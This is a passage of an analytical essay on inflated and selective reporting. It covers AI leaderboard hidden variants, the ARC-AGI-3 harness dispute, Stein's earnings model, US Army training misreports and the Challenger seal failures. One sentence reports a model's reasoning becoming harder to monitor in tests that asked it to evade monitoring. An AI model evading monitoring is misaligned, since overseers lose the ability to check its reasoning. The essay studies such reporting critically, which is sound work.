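LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected several of the claims. LMArena's operators said that they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. They said large companies submitted more because they developed more models. They also said they had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two or three times as many as they had tested for xAI or OpenAI.

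They objected that the spread of the scores in the simulation was arbitrary and determined the result. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation drew numbers from a normal distribution and did not use the Bradley–Terry model. The version of the paper that reports a 50-point gain in its text describes simulated contests and a Bradley–Terry fit, which would answer the second objection but not the first.

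In its own analysis, LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This estimate is believable, and by the formula above it corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points per score, less than in Cohere's experiment. LMArena also argued that the gain soon disappears, because visitors keep voting after the model's release and the new votes are independent of the luck in the earlier ones.

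How soon the luck fades depends on what the site does with the old votes. If it pools them with the new ones, a model that starts with 11 points of luck from 3,000 votes has 5.5 after another 3,000, and it takes about 30,000 new votes to get down to 1. If the site counts only the votes cast after the release, the luck is gone at once. During the first days, when a new model gets most of its publicity, the choice could move it several places in a crowded part of the ranking.

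### A better model or a luckier score

The operators and their critics were partly measuring different things. LMArena's figure of 11 points applies to identical submissions, where only luck separates the scores. Singh and colleagues' simulation starts from variants whose true quality may differ, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. The Decoder quoted the operators' defence that helping models to suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing".

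A simple calculation can separate real quality from luck. Suppose the true quality of 27 variants and the error in their scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will be about 28 points above the family's average. Half of that lead is real and half is luck, so the variant would score about 14 points above the average in a second test with fresh votes. The whole lead would disappear in the second test if the variants were all equally good, and almost none of it would if their quality varied much more than the errors did.

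This makes the charge against Meta hard to judge. Nobody outside the company and the site has the scores of the 27 variants or can tell how much they differed. Picking the best of several candidates is normal engineering, and Singh and colleagues describe it as very common at the end of development. An employee who saw all 27 scores could sincerely believe that the winner was the best model and that its score described it fairly. She could be wrong about both, because a better variant may have scored lower by chance, and the winner's score is probably somewhat too high.

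Even with fresh votes, a variant may be better at winning votes without being better at anything else. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the Llama 4 model on the site was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version Meta had released for download. The customised model's score may well have been accurate, but the public could mistake it for the score of a model they could use.

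Singh and colleagues looked for the same effect in training. They trained a model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of requests similar to those on the site. When the share of Arena data rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result does not carry over to a ranking by human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI model as the judge. Singh and colleagues say the two rankings correlate at 98.6%. That supports using ArenaHard to rank ordinary models, but it is weaker support for using it to rank models trained specifically on this type of data.

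### What the leaderboard changed

After the dispute, LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. The written policy (LMArena, 2025) applies the label to any model that visitors tested anonymously before its release, however many variants there were, but doesn't specify how many new votes are "enough" to remove it.

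Private testing continues. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, allows providers to test several variants of a model before they release one. They receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant during testing. But once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score at the end. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records many new models and several changes of method between late April and October 2026, but no change to the rules on private variants.

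Arena has done more about the problem that Llama 4 raised. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a provider who wants a leaderboard score shortly before a public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked for one after finding that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in contests, while the official list had 47.

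These changes make the published scores more accurate but do not disclose the missing ones. LMArena's undated post *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests.

### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

A reader who sees one model ahead of another does not know how many variants the winner's developer tried. Yang and Chen ask how many undisclosed variants there could have been before the lead stopped being good evidence that the developer has a better model than its rival.

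They tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions, they checked whether each model's lead over the one ranked just below it was larger than chance would explain. Only three of the 394 leads passed this test, even before the researchers made any allowance for hidden variants.

The models in those 391 pairs may still differ in quality. With 395 models in one list, neighbours are bound to have similar scores, and models a hundred places apart might differ clearly. But when a developer announces that its model has overtaken the next one on such a list, the data usually cannot confirm the claim, even if the developer tried only one variant. On this leaderboard, noise is a much more common problem than hidden selection.

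Hidden selection matters for the few leads large enough to pass. The top model on the older version of the leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. Luck would produce a lead that large less than 0.5% of the time if the developer tried only one variant, but the chance could be as high as 12% if the developer tried 27, depending on how similar the variants were. The third-placed model's lead was no longer supported if its developer tried as few as three variants. On the newer version, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained supported under every adjustment Yang and Chen showed. They took the figure of 27 from the dispute over Meta and have no evidence that any developer on this leaderboard tried that many.

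The correlation between variants is hard to estimate. In the settings that Yang and Chen examined, 27 related variants raised the bar as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. They trained several versions of one small model and compared their answers. Over all the questions together, the correlation was 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and shorter benchmarks give noisier results. In an example with two benchmarks, 1,319 school mathematics problems produced 91% of the variance in the average score, and 14,042 general questions produced the rest. The versions disagreed more on the mathematics, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46.

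With s = 10 and 27 variants, the formula gives an inflation of about 15 points for a correlation of 0.46 and about 6 for 0.90. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole school subjects, rather than single questions, as the random sample in the larger benchmark. A developer who wanted to tell readers how much its selection had inflated a score would first have to decide what counts as chance.

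### Choosing the conditions of the test

A developer can also choose between ways of running the same test. A clear case arose in September 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the ARC Prize foundation. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, and the score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with people. An AI model plays through a harness, the surrounding software that controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next.

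ARC Prize originally used one simple harness for every company's models. OpenAI objected to this harness in July 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again and again. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of earlier moves. The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, which is a sensible reason to prefer them.

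When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on games it does not make public. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works on a problem before it answers.

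| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A note to its tables adds that all scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. The choice of harness made a 37-point difference, whereas reporting the highest score hardly mattered here, since the six scores on OpenAI's preferred harness lie within about 3 points of one another.

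ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should be able to solve the games with it. The other harness shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize called both results state of the art, praised Astra's progress and wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

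Both scores are genuine, and OpenAI discloses in a footnote to its table that Astra ran on the company's own harness with two settings changed. But the same row compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both measured on the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. OpenAI had itself argued five weeks earlier that the Standard harness underrated Sol.

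Disclosing the difference in a footnote did not prevent some readers from getting the wrong impression. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the difference, and says that the comparison ran widely elsewhere. The omission was avoidable, since Buntz (2026) reported both of Astra's scores on the day of the launch in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

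The case fits the shaded version of structural hypocrisy better than the knowing one. OpenAI had given a technical argument for its harness before Astra's release, so it did not invent the reason to explain this score. Somebody still decided to put numbers that were not directly comparable in one row, and that person could defend each number. Any company whose model does better under its own settings has the same reason to prefer them. Strands Agents, which offers its own harness, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands has an interest in making that claim, but if it is even roughly right, much of the gap between Astra and its rival in OpenAI's table comes from the software rather than the models.

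### Evidence on the other side

Companies sometimes publish results that don't flatter them, as OpenAI's announcement shows. Its tables show Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They also show Astra behind on a general intelligence index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring.

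The best counterexample is OpenAI's reporting of Astra's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI noted that the model might have seen older flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and OpenAI printed this figure beneath the perfect score. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the gap does not show how inflated the first score was. But a company that only wanted to impress readers would not have needed to run the second test or publish the result.

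Even so, the opening paragraph includes the 100% but leaves out the 39.0%. It also mentions the perfect or nearly perfect scores on mathematics and ARC-AGI-3, but none of the tests on which Astra trailed. A reader who stops there misses the fairly balanced account in the tables. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish the 39.0%, since it was far above Sol's 5.5%.

Revisions after the launch are harder to interpret. TNW, citing an investigation by Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it. The company changed Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test from 4.2% to 2% and back again, and Claude Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics benchmark from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. In TNW's view most of the changes favoured Astra, although two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up. Five changes are too few to show whether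 the revisions consistently favoured Astra. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the software and the run. That is true, but the same variation allows a company that can choose among runs to report the favourable ones.

### Publishing every run

Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was that Arena permanently publish the score of every model submitted, including private variants. A reader who could see all 27 scores could correct for selection, because they would know how many variants were tested and how much the scores varied. The developer could still release its favourite variant. Singh and colleagues see no reasonable scientific justification for letting a few providers withhold results.

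There are practical objections to publishing every Arena result. A company might not want rivals to learn how its unfinished models perform, and it could avoid this by testing variants in-house and submitting only the one that did best. The public would then see one score on Arena. If different people voted in the in-house tests, that score would at least not be inflated by the luck that helped the variant get selected, because Arena's voters would be testing it afresh.

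Skreta and Veldkamp note that a credit rating agency and an issuer negotiate over a security's design, so the version that received a disappointing shadow rating rarely goes on sale. A rule that issuers must publish all ratings of the securities they sell would therefore reveal few of these disappointing ratings. Arena's policy of listing only publicly available models has the same weakness, since a variant that did badly never becomes public.

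Skreta and Veldkamp also considered making investors pay for ratings. Investors have no reason to fool themselves, so they would use every rating they bought, and the bias would disappear. But each investor would prefer to wait for someone else to pay, so the market for ratings could collapse. In that case, they argue, biased ratings may be better than none. A leaderboard that relied on users of AI models for funding would face the same problem.

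Retesting the winning variant is easier than publishing everything, and it removes the effect of luck from its score. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on several leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July, which shows that the site can leave out earlier votes. If it did this for every model at release, hidden variants could no longer inflate a score by chance, though they could still help a company find the variant that best suits Arena's voters.

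Neither remedy deals fully with the choice of conditions. ARC Prize has promised to report results from both harnesses from now on, clearly labelled. If OpenAI's table had done the same, it would have prevented the misleading comparison. But nobody can publish results for every possible harness, because a company can always build another. Vincent Sunn Chen, a researcher at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that settings and scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure.

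## Exaggeration that everyone expects

A note on how a company chose its figures helps readers who would otherwise take them at face value. Other readers already assume that a report exaggerates, and its writer knows this. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explained why people may keep exaggerating even when it fools nobody.

The economist Jeremy Stein showed that a manager who wants a high share price can have a reason to inflate earnings even if investors cannot be systematically fooled. Many of his colleagues agreed that investors would not be fooled, but concluded that managers therefore had no reason to inflate earnings.

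### Stein's managers

In Stein's model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody, including the managers, can observe the two parts separately. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast future earnings.

A manager can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's. She might spend less on client service, or raise prices and lose customers who would have come back. This borrowing is expensive because she gives up investments that would have earned more than the firm's cost of capital, and each extra dollar borrowed costs more than the last. Investors cannot see how much she has borrowed because spending on client loyalty looks like any other operating expense.

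The manager also cares about today's share price. Stein assumes that each year the manager collects her dividend, sells a fraction π of her shares and keeps the rest. A takeover threat or a need to issue new stock would give her a similar reason to care about the current price.

Investors work out how much a manager in her position would borrow and subtract it from the earnings they see. They get it right. But she cannot lower their estimate by borrowing less, because they would not notice, so she treats it as fixed. She borrows until the last dollar costs her firm c′ dollars of next year's earnings, where

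c′ = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the discount rate on the firm's stock, and α is the weight investors put on the latest earnings when they forecast. If π is zero, c′ equals 1 + r and she borrows nothing.

Suppose r is 10%, she sells a tenth of her shares each year, and α is one half. An extra dollar of earnings gives her a dollar in dividends. It also leads investors to expect 50 cents more in every future year, which adds $5 to the value of her shares. She sells a tenth of them, so she gains another 50 cents. She weighs this $1.50 against next year's loss, which she bears on only nine-tenths of her shares and discounts at 10%. She breaks even when that loss is $1.83. She will therefore turn down an invisible investment that returns 80%, although any return above 10% would make the firm more valuable.

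Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better if managers never borrowed and investors never subtracted anything, but if investors trusted the figures, each manager would have a reason to inflate them. The pressure is strongest where current earnings are a good guide to the future. It should be weak in a biotechnology start-up whose value depends on a drug it has not yet developed.

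The paper is theoretical, but it includes one suggestive case. Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, had a subsidiary that invested in small technology firms. Until accounting standards changed in 1985, those firms' running losses did not appear in Analog's own income statement. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's spending on its own research kept growing. The model would predict this drop, but a single company could have had other reasons to cut back, and Stein suggested a broader study.

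Critics of the theory explain managers' complaints about stock market pressure differently. Michael Jensen argued that the pressure disciplines managers who would otherwise waste shareholders' money, in which case some of the investments they give up were not worth making. Stein thought both effects were real, but warned that the one he described was difficult to test because managers are most likely to sacrifice investments that do not show up clearly in the accounts.

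### A reporter and an audience

Stein's managers report real earnings, so they do not have to lie. The harm comes from what they gave up to get those earnings. In a simpler model, people who make false statements can be caught in the same trap.

A reporter adds b points to the truth. He gains 4 for each point by which his audience overrates him, and he pays b²/2 for the exaggeration, in effort, risk or discomfort. The audience expects everyone to add a certain amount and subtracts it. His payoff is

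4 × (b − expected b) − b²/2

| Points added | Audience expects 0 | Audience expects 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −16 |
| 2 | 6 | −10 |
| 4 | 8 | −8 |
| 6 | 6 | −10 |

The best choice is 4 in both columns. Each extra point gains the reporter 4, whatever the audience expects, and reduces his payoff by about the number of points already added, so he stops at 4. If the audience expects this, he ends up with −8. Everyone would prefer all reporters to be honest and believed, with each getting 0. But a lone exaggerator would then get 8, so honesty would not last.

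A reporter can't escape the custom on his own either. If he tells the truth to an audience that expects 4 extra points, he looks 4 points worse than he is and gets −16. So he may dislike the custom and still be right to follow it.

More suspicion would not reduce the exaggeration. If the audience began to expect 6, every figure in the last column would fall by 8, and adding 4 would still be the best choice. Smaller rewards would reduce it. If each point of overrating were worth 2 instead of 4, the reporter would add only 2. An inspection that let the audience see b would also reduce it, because the reporter would then lose something by exaggerating and gain nothing. The model therefore meets every condition of the three-part test: the reports err upwards, a new reporter would exaggerate as much as the old one, and a change in the rewards would reduce the exaggeration.

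### Misstatement and deception

A misstatement is a statement that is false in its ordinary meaning. Deception also requires that someone comes to believe something false and, on most accounts, that the speaker intended this. In the model, a reporter who adds the expected 4 points makes a misstatement but deceives nobody, because the audience subtracts 4 points and arrives at the truth. If a newcomer who doesn't know the custom reports honestly, the audience still subtracts 4 points and forms a false picture of him, even though what he said was true.

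Now suppose a quarter of the audience are outsiders who take the statement literally. The reporter's best choice is still to add 4 points. The insiders still judge him correctly, but the outsiders overrate him by 4 points, so the statement misleads them even though it is a harmless formality to most of the audience.

The outsiders also change how much reporters gain or lose from the custom. If q is the share of literal readers, and the reporter's gain depends on the average reader, his payoff is 16q − 8. If a quarter of readers take him literally, he gets −4, which is still worse than general honesty. He gets 0 if half do and 4 if three-quarters do. Once most readers are outsiders, reporters as a group profit from the custom and have no reason to want it to end.

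This weakens a defence insiders sometimes offer, that everyone knows how to read such figures. Their colleagues may know, but the public may see the report too, and someone who has spent years inside an organisation is badly placed to judge how outsiders will read it.

The model also overstates what insiders can learn from a report, because it assumes that everyone exaggerates by the same amount. But many real reports have a ceiling. Suppose three army companies complete 70%, 85% and 95% of their training and all report 100%. A reader who knows the custom won't believe the figure, but she can't work out the three true figures or even tell which company did worst.

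### Training reports in the US Army

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study by two retired officers at the US Army War College, examines reports of this kind. It starts with the amount of training the Army requires. A 2002 War College study had counted 297 days of mandatory training for company commanders to fit into 256 available days, so a company that wasted no time could have completed about 86% of it. In 2012 the Army's Inspector General visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing to deploy could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

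Units could rarely report that they had not finished, so Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras asked what the units reported instead. According to STEM-Talk (2017), a podcast that interviewed Wong, the idea came partly from a conversation between the two men. Wong asked what Gerras was doing at his computer, and Gerras admitted he was claiming to have done mandatory training that he had not done.

They held discussions with "scores of officers", including captains at two Army posts, majors at a third, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. In most discussions, the officers at first firmly denied misreporting. After about twenty minutes, they began to mention things that did not fit their denials, and once they had conceded that they sometimes misreported, they readily gave more examples.

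One captain described an online course that every soldier had to take. A nine-man squad would choose its cleverest member, who took the course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another captain had to complete quarterly training on sexual assault during a deployment. His unit gathered the platoons round their radios and told them, "Don't touch girls." A third reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would break down if anyone ordered them to move.

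The officers seldom called this lying. They called it "hand waving, fudging, massaging, or checking the box", or said they had set priorities or met the intent of an order. To "pencil-whip" training was to record it without doing it. One senior officer said of his carefully qualified answers, "It's not quibbling—it's assuming risk." According to Goodpods' summary of the interview, Wong explains that "prioritize" means the unit did not do the task but will report that it did.

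### Who believes the reports?

The people who received the figures knew how officers produced them. Asked whether units sent in inaccurate data, one Pentagon staff officer replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." Another said that nobody believed the data. Wong and Gerras call the arrangement "mutually agreed deception". If both sides know that the figures are wrong, "deception" is too strong a word for their exchange, although the figures are still misstatements.

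Honest officers faced much the same choice as the reporter in the last column of the table. One officer imagined a company commander who truthfully reported that 85% of his soldiers had attended a class on human trafficking. Every other commander would have reported full attendance, so the honest one would look like the only one who had failed. Another officer compared his colleagues to vultures waiting for somebody to tell the truth and expose himself. Standing out was riskier because the Army was shrinking at the time.

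Stein's model fits these officers imperfectly. His managers inflate their earnings because they gain from it, whereas many of the officers had orders that nobody could carry out in full. The officers also gave reasons that had little to do with their careers, such as letting soldiers go on leave or getting hot showers for men returning from patrol. Wong and Gerras are wary of these reasons, because an appeal to the good of the troops can also hide an officer's interest in promotion.

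Some false reports went to people who did not expect them to be false. One captain changed the recorded distance between a lieutenant and an explosion so that nobody would evacuate the lieutenant for a possible brain injury while the unit was handing over to its replacement. That report worked only if its readers believed it. Officers disagreed about which omissions were acceptable. Some thought it fine not to report a gun fired by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. A reader at headquarters who is used to discounting training figures cannot tell which other reports to discount.

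War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves*, a commentary on the study, says the study's language could come from coverage of a corporate scandal such as Enron. The Pentagon staff were in a better position than Enron's investors, many of whom believed the company's accounts until shortly before it collapsed. The public and Congress may be more like the investors. Wong and Gerras write that the façade lets the Army answer questions from Congress on time, and that senior leaders present the number of sexual assault response coordinators as fact although the data are obviously suspect. They also cite a poll in which 55% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in military leaders and 6% had the same confidence in the leaders of Congress.

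None of this shows that anyone in Congress believed a particular false figure. The researchers spoke to people who sent and received reports inside the Army, and a poll about confidence in generals does not measure belief in training statistics. Members of Congress who have served, or who employ former officers, may discount the figures as heavily as the Pentagon does. The study is much stronger evidence that people inside an organisation expect misstatements than that the organisation misrepresents itself to the public.

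### What the discussions can establish

The evidence consists of anonymous anecdotes, as Army Times (2015) noted, but anecdotes can establish that a practice exists if officers at several posts and of several ranks independently describe it in the same slang. The officers can also explain how the practice works and who knows about it, which a questionnaire might miss. Their admissions are fairly credible because they went against the officers' interests and self-image.

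The discussions cannot show how common the practice is, because Wong and Gerras do not describe how they chose the participants, and they picked the quotations. If they had chosen 60 officers at random and all 60 had admitted misreporting, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of officers had misreported something. Without random selection, 60 admissions would not support any such estimate. Their statement that most Army officers routinely lie, which they call brash, therefore goes beyond their data. The group format may also have affected the answers. After hearing others confess, participants may have found it easier to be frank, or may have started to describe ordinary rounding as deceit.

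Evidence on the three-part test is uneven. The training reports overstated compliance, while assessments of partner forces in combat zones erred in both directions. A colonel recalled that the ratings fell when his unit arrived and rose when it was about to leave, so that each unit appeared to have improved its partner.

The condition on new staff has better support here than it usually gets. In 1970 another War College study found inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army" and quoted a captain who said officers had to lie, cheat and steal to meet impossible demands. Almost none of those officers can still have been serving by 2015. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the Pentagon staff, who had once sent in false figures and now received them from their successors. In remarks that Goodpods reproduces, Wong himself draws the structural conclusion, saying that the study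 does not describe "an institution full of liars" but a system that puts an onerous burden on people to do everything and report that they have done it.

The condition on incentives has the weakest support. In *Army's paradox*, Wong and Gerras's colleague Charles Allen restates their thesis as a causal claim, that excessive requirements drive the falsification. But the discussions show only that officers explain their conduct this way, and people who have misreported something have a reason to blame the system. Wong and Gerras proposed that a central authority cut the number of requirements, that commanders accept reports of 85%, and that the Army check minor matters by sampling or audit instead of asking for an officer's signature. The Army could use these proposals to test the causal claim. If it cut the required training for half its brigades and then compared unit records with surprise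 inspections, it could see whether honesty improved where full compliance was possible.

Seven years later, Wong and Gerras (2022) published a retrospective called *Still Lying to Ourselves*. The title implies that they thought the problem had persisted. Such persistence fits the structural explanation, but it does not show how much is due to the requirements and how much to a habit that officers now learn from one another.

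### Do AI insiders discount their own announcements?

There is little evidence that people in the AI industry privately discount claims that outsiders take literally. Such evidence would have to show both that insiders discount the claims and that outsiders take them literally, but most of what exists is argument about motives.

Critics of exaggeration usually target forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. They suspect that near dates attract money, and that a forecaster who says his reasons are too dangerous to publish is relying on a claim nobody can check. In a cautionary example from brain research, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that a human brain would be simulated within ten years. The European Union later funded the Human Brain Project, which he founded, but it did not produce the simulated brain. This failure does not show whether Markram's colleagues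 discounted the date when he announced it, or whether the officials who approved the money believed it.

Defenders of short forecasts concede that businesses are probably too optimistic. They point out that many people who expect rapid progress work at universities or nonprofit organisations, although these need grants and donors too. They also object to calling a forecast a lie when the forecaster may believe it and merely be biased. This objection matters because Stein's mechanism requires the speaker to know that he is exaggerating. When an audience discounts a sincere optimist's forecast, it is correcting his error rather than following a custom they share.

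The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is a slightly closer example, because specialists and some news outlets interpreted the same table differently. But the score was accurate under the stated conditions, so this was selective reporting rather than a customary falsehood.

A direct test would not be difficult to design. Before a company announces that a product will reach some level of ability by a given date, researchers could anonymously ask a random sample of its engineers how likely they think this is. After the announcement, they could ask other specialists, investors, journalists and members of the public how likely they thought the company was claiming it to be. If the engineers said 20%, and specialists took the announcement to mean 20% but the public took it to mean 90%, the custom would mislead only people outside the field. If the engineers also said 90%, the company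 might still be wrong, but its engineers would believe what it had told the public.

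## How sincere people inside come to hold a false picture

Engineers who sincerely repeat an inflated figure may never have seen the evidence against it, or may have got used to that evidence gradually. They may have interpreted it in their employer's favour. Or the organisation may have attracted people who already believed the figure. In each case the engineers honestly report a mistaken belief, but the remedies differ. Showing staff the full evidence should help those who haven't seen it, but will probably do little for people who took the job because they were already convinced.

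The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger is an unusually well-documented case. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, including a schoolteacher. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, writes that NASA had won Congress's support for the shuttle by insisting that it would make space flight "routine and economical".

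### Seals that hot gas was never meant to reach

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, with the second as a backup. Putty was meant to keep the burning gas away from both. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

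The first warning came in 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the second ring without contact. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged, and he wrote two further memos that his branch chief signed. The commission found no reply to either. Thiokol's engineers didn't think the movement would cause significant problems.

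In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup might fail, and reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers approved a waiver. Some of them still believed in the backup. Glynn Lunney, a programme manager involved in the waiver, said he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time".

By then hot gas had damaged a ring. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that the gas had eroded the ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The headquarters review before the next flight did not mention this. In February 1984 gas eroded rings in two joints on one flight, and Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. NASA therefore decided to fly and accept some erosion.

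Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later described the margin of safety as "a factor of two and a half". He was comparing the 0.053 inches of erosion with the 0.125 inches that a ring had lost in a later test and still sealed. His questioner pointed out that the flight reviews had compared 0.090 with 0.095, a margin of about 5%.

In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its seals at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. Soot blew past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and heat affected a joint's second ring for the first time. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

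Three months later, gas burned 0.171 inches into the first ring in a nozzle joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum. That ring had never sealed, and the gas had started to erode the second. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold that managers had to address before each flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

The engineers thought this failure had happened because the pressure test before launch was too gentle, which let the putty hide a faulty ring, so they raised the test pressure. But the stronger test also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas reached the rings through them. As the pressure went up in two steps, the share of flights with trouble in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure each joint passed the test.

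### How damage became normal

Vaughan, a sociologist, calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept results that once counted as warnings. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she began her research expecting to find misconduct, but changed her mind in the National Archives. After reading the documents behind the commission's report, she decided that the commissioners had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used.

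On her account, the engineers first treated each new kind of damage as an increased risk. They looked for a cause, usually found one specific to that flight, fixed it, and showed by tests and calculations that the seal could tolerate the damage. Then they reclassified the damage as acceptable and judged the next incident against the new standard. Nobody thought it odd that parts came back damaged, because the design was new and the shuttle was reusable. The engineers might have stopped if all the damage had appeared at once or come from one obvious cause.

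Schedule pressure also mattered, though Vaughan doesn't think anyone consciously traded safety for flights. The engineers knew that the boosters worked but not why they behaved as they did. Finding out would have meant a long halt, and the agency had promised frequent flights and needed the income from commercial satellites. Following every procedure also reassured people that their conclusions were sound.

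Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because people took each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 8% of the time. If the risk had been 4%, they would have happened 38% of the time. People could therefore use the record to rule out a very high risk, but not a fairly high one.

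Vaughan's account fits the early years better than the later ones. She writes that most launches had no booster anomalies and that those that occurred seemed random. In the commission's table of O-ring damage, two of the first nine flights show erosion, soot or heating, and the boosters of one of the nine were lost at sea. But twelve of the next fifteen flights show such damage, including six in a row between January and August 1985. Many of the marks were slight, and they were in different kinds of joint, which may be why the engineers could treat them as separate problems. Still, the damage was common by 1985, and the engineers had decided it was harmless.

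### What reached the top

Even if the engineers had talked themselves into accepting the damage, somebody outside their group might have stopped them. Vaughan explains why nobody did with structural secrecy, in which division of labour, hierarchy and distance keep people in an organisation from knowing what others in it know, even when no one hides anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and the senior managers who reviewed each flight relied on summaries and briefings by the people who had worked on those parts.

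After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall. According to the analysis, low temperature had made it more likely that gas would blow past the rings. For the headquarters review nine days later, somebody cut it to one page and left out the temperature. Part of the justification for the risk on that page was "redundancy", a backup NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier. The managers responsible for launches did not learn about the launch constraint or the waivers either. After the accident John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

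Record-keeping made this worse. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a team was still trying to solve it. When asked why he had proposed this, Brian Russell of Thiokol said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. According to Mulloy, he and a colleague rejected the request, but the staff who ran the system mistakenly marked the problem as closed five days before the launch. As a result, participants in the final review were not reminded of it.

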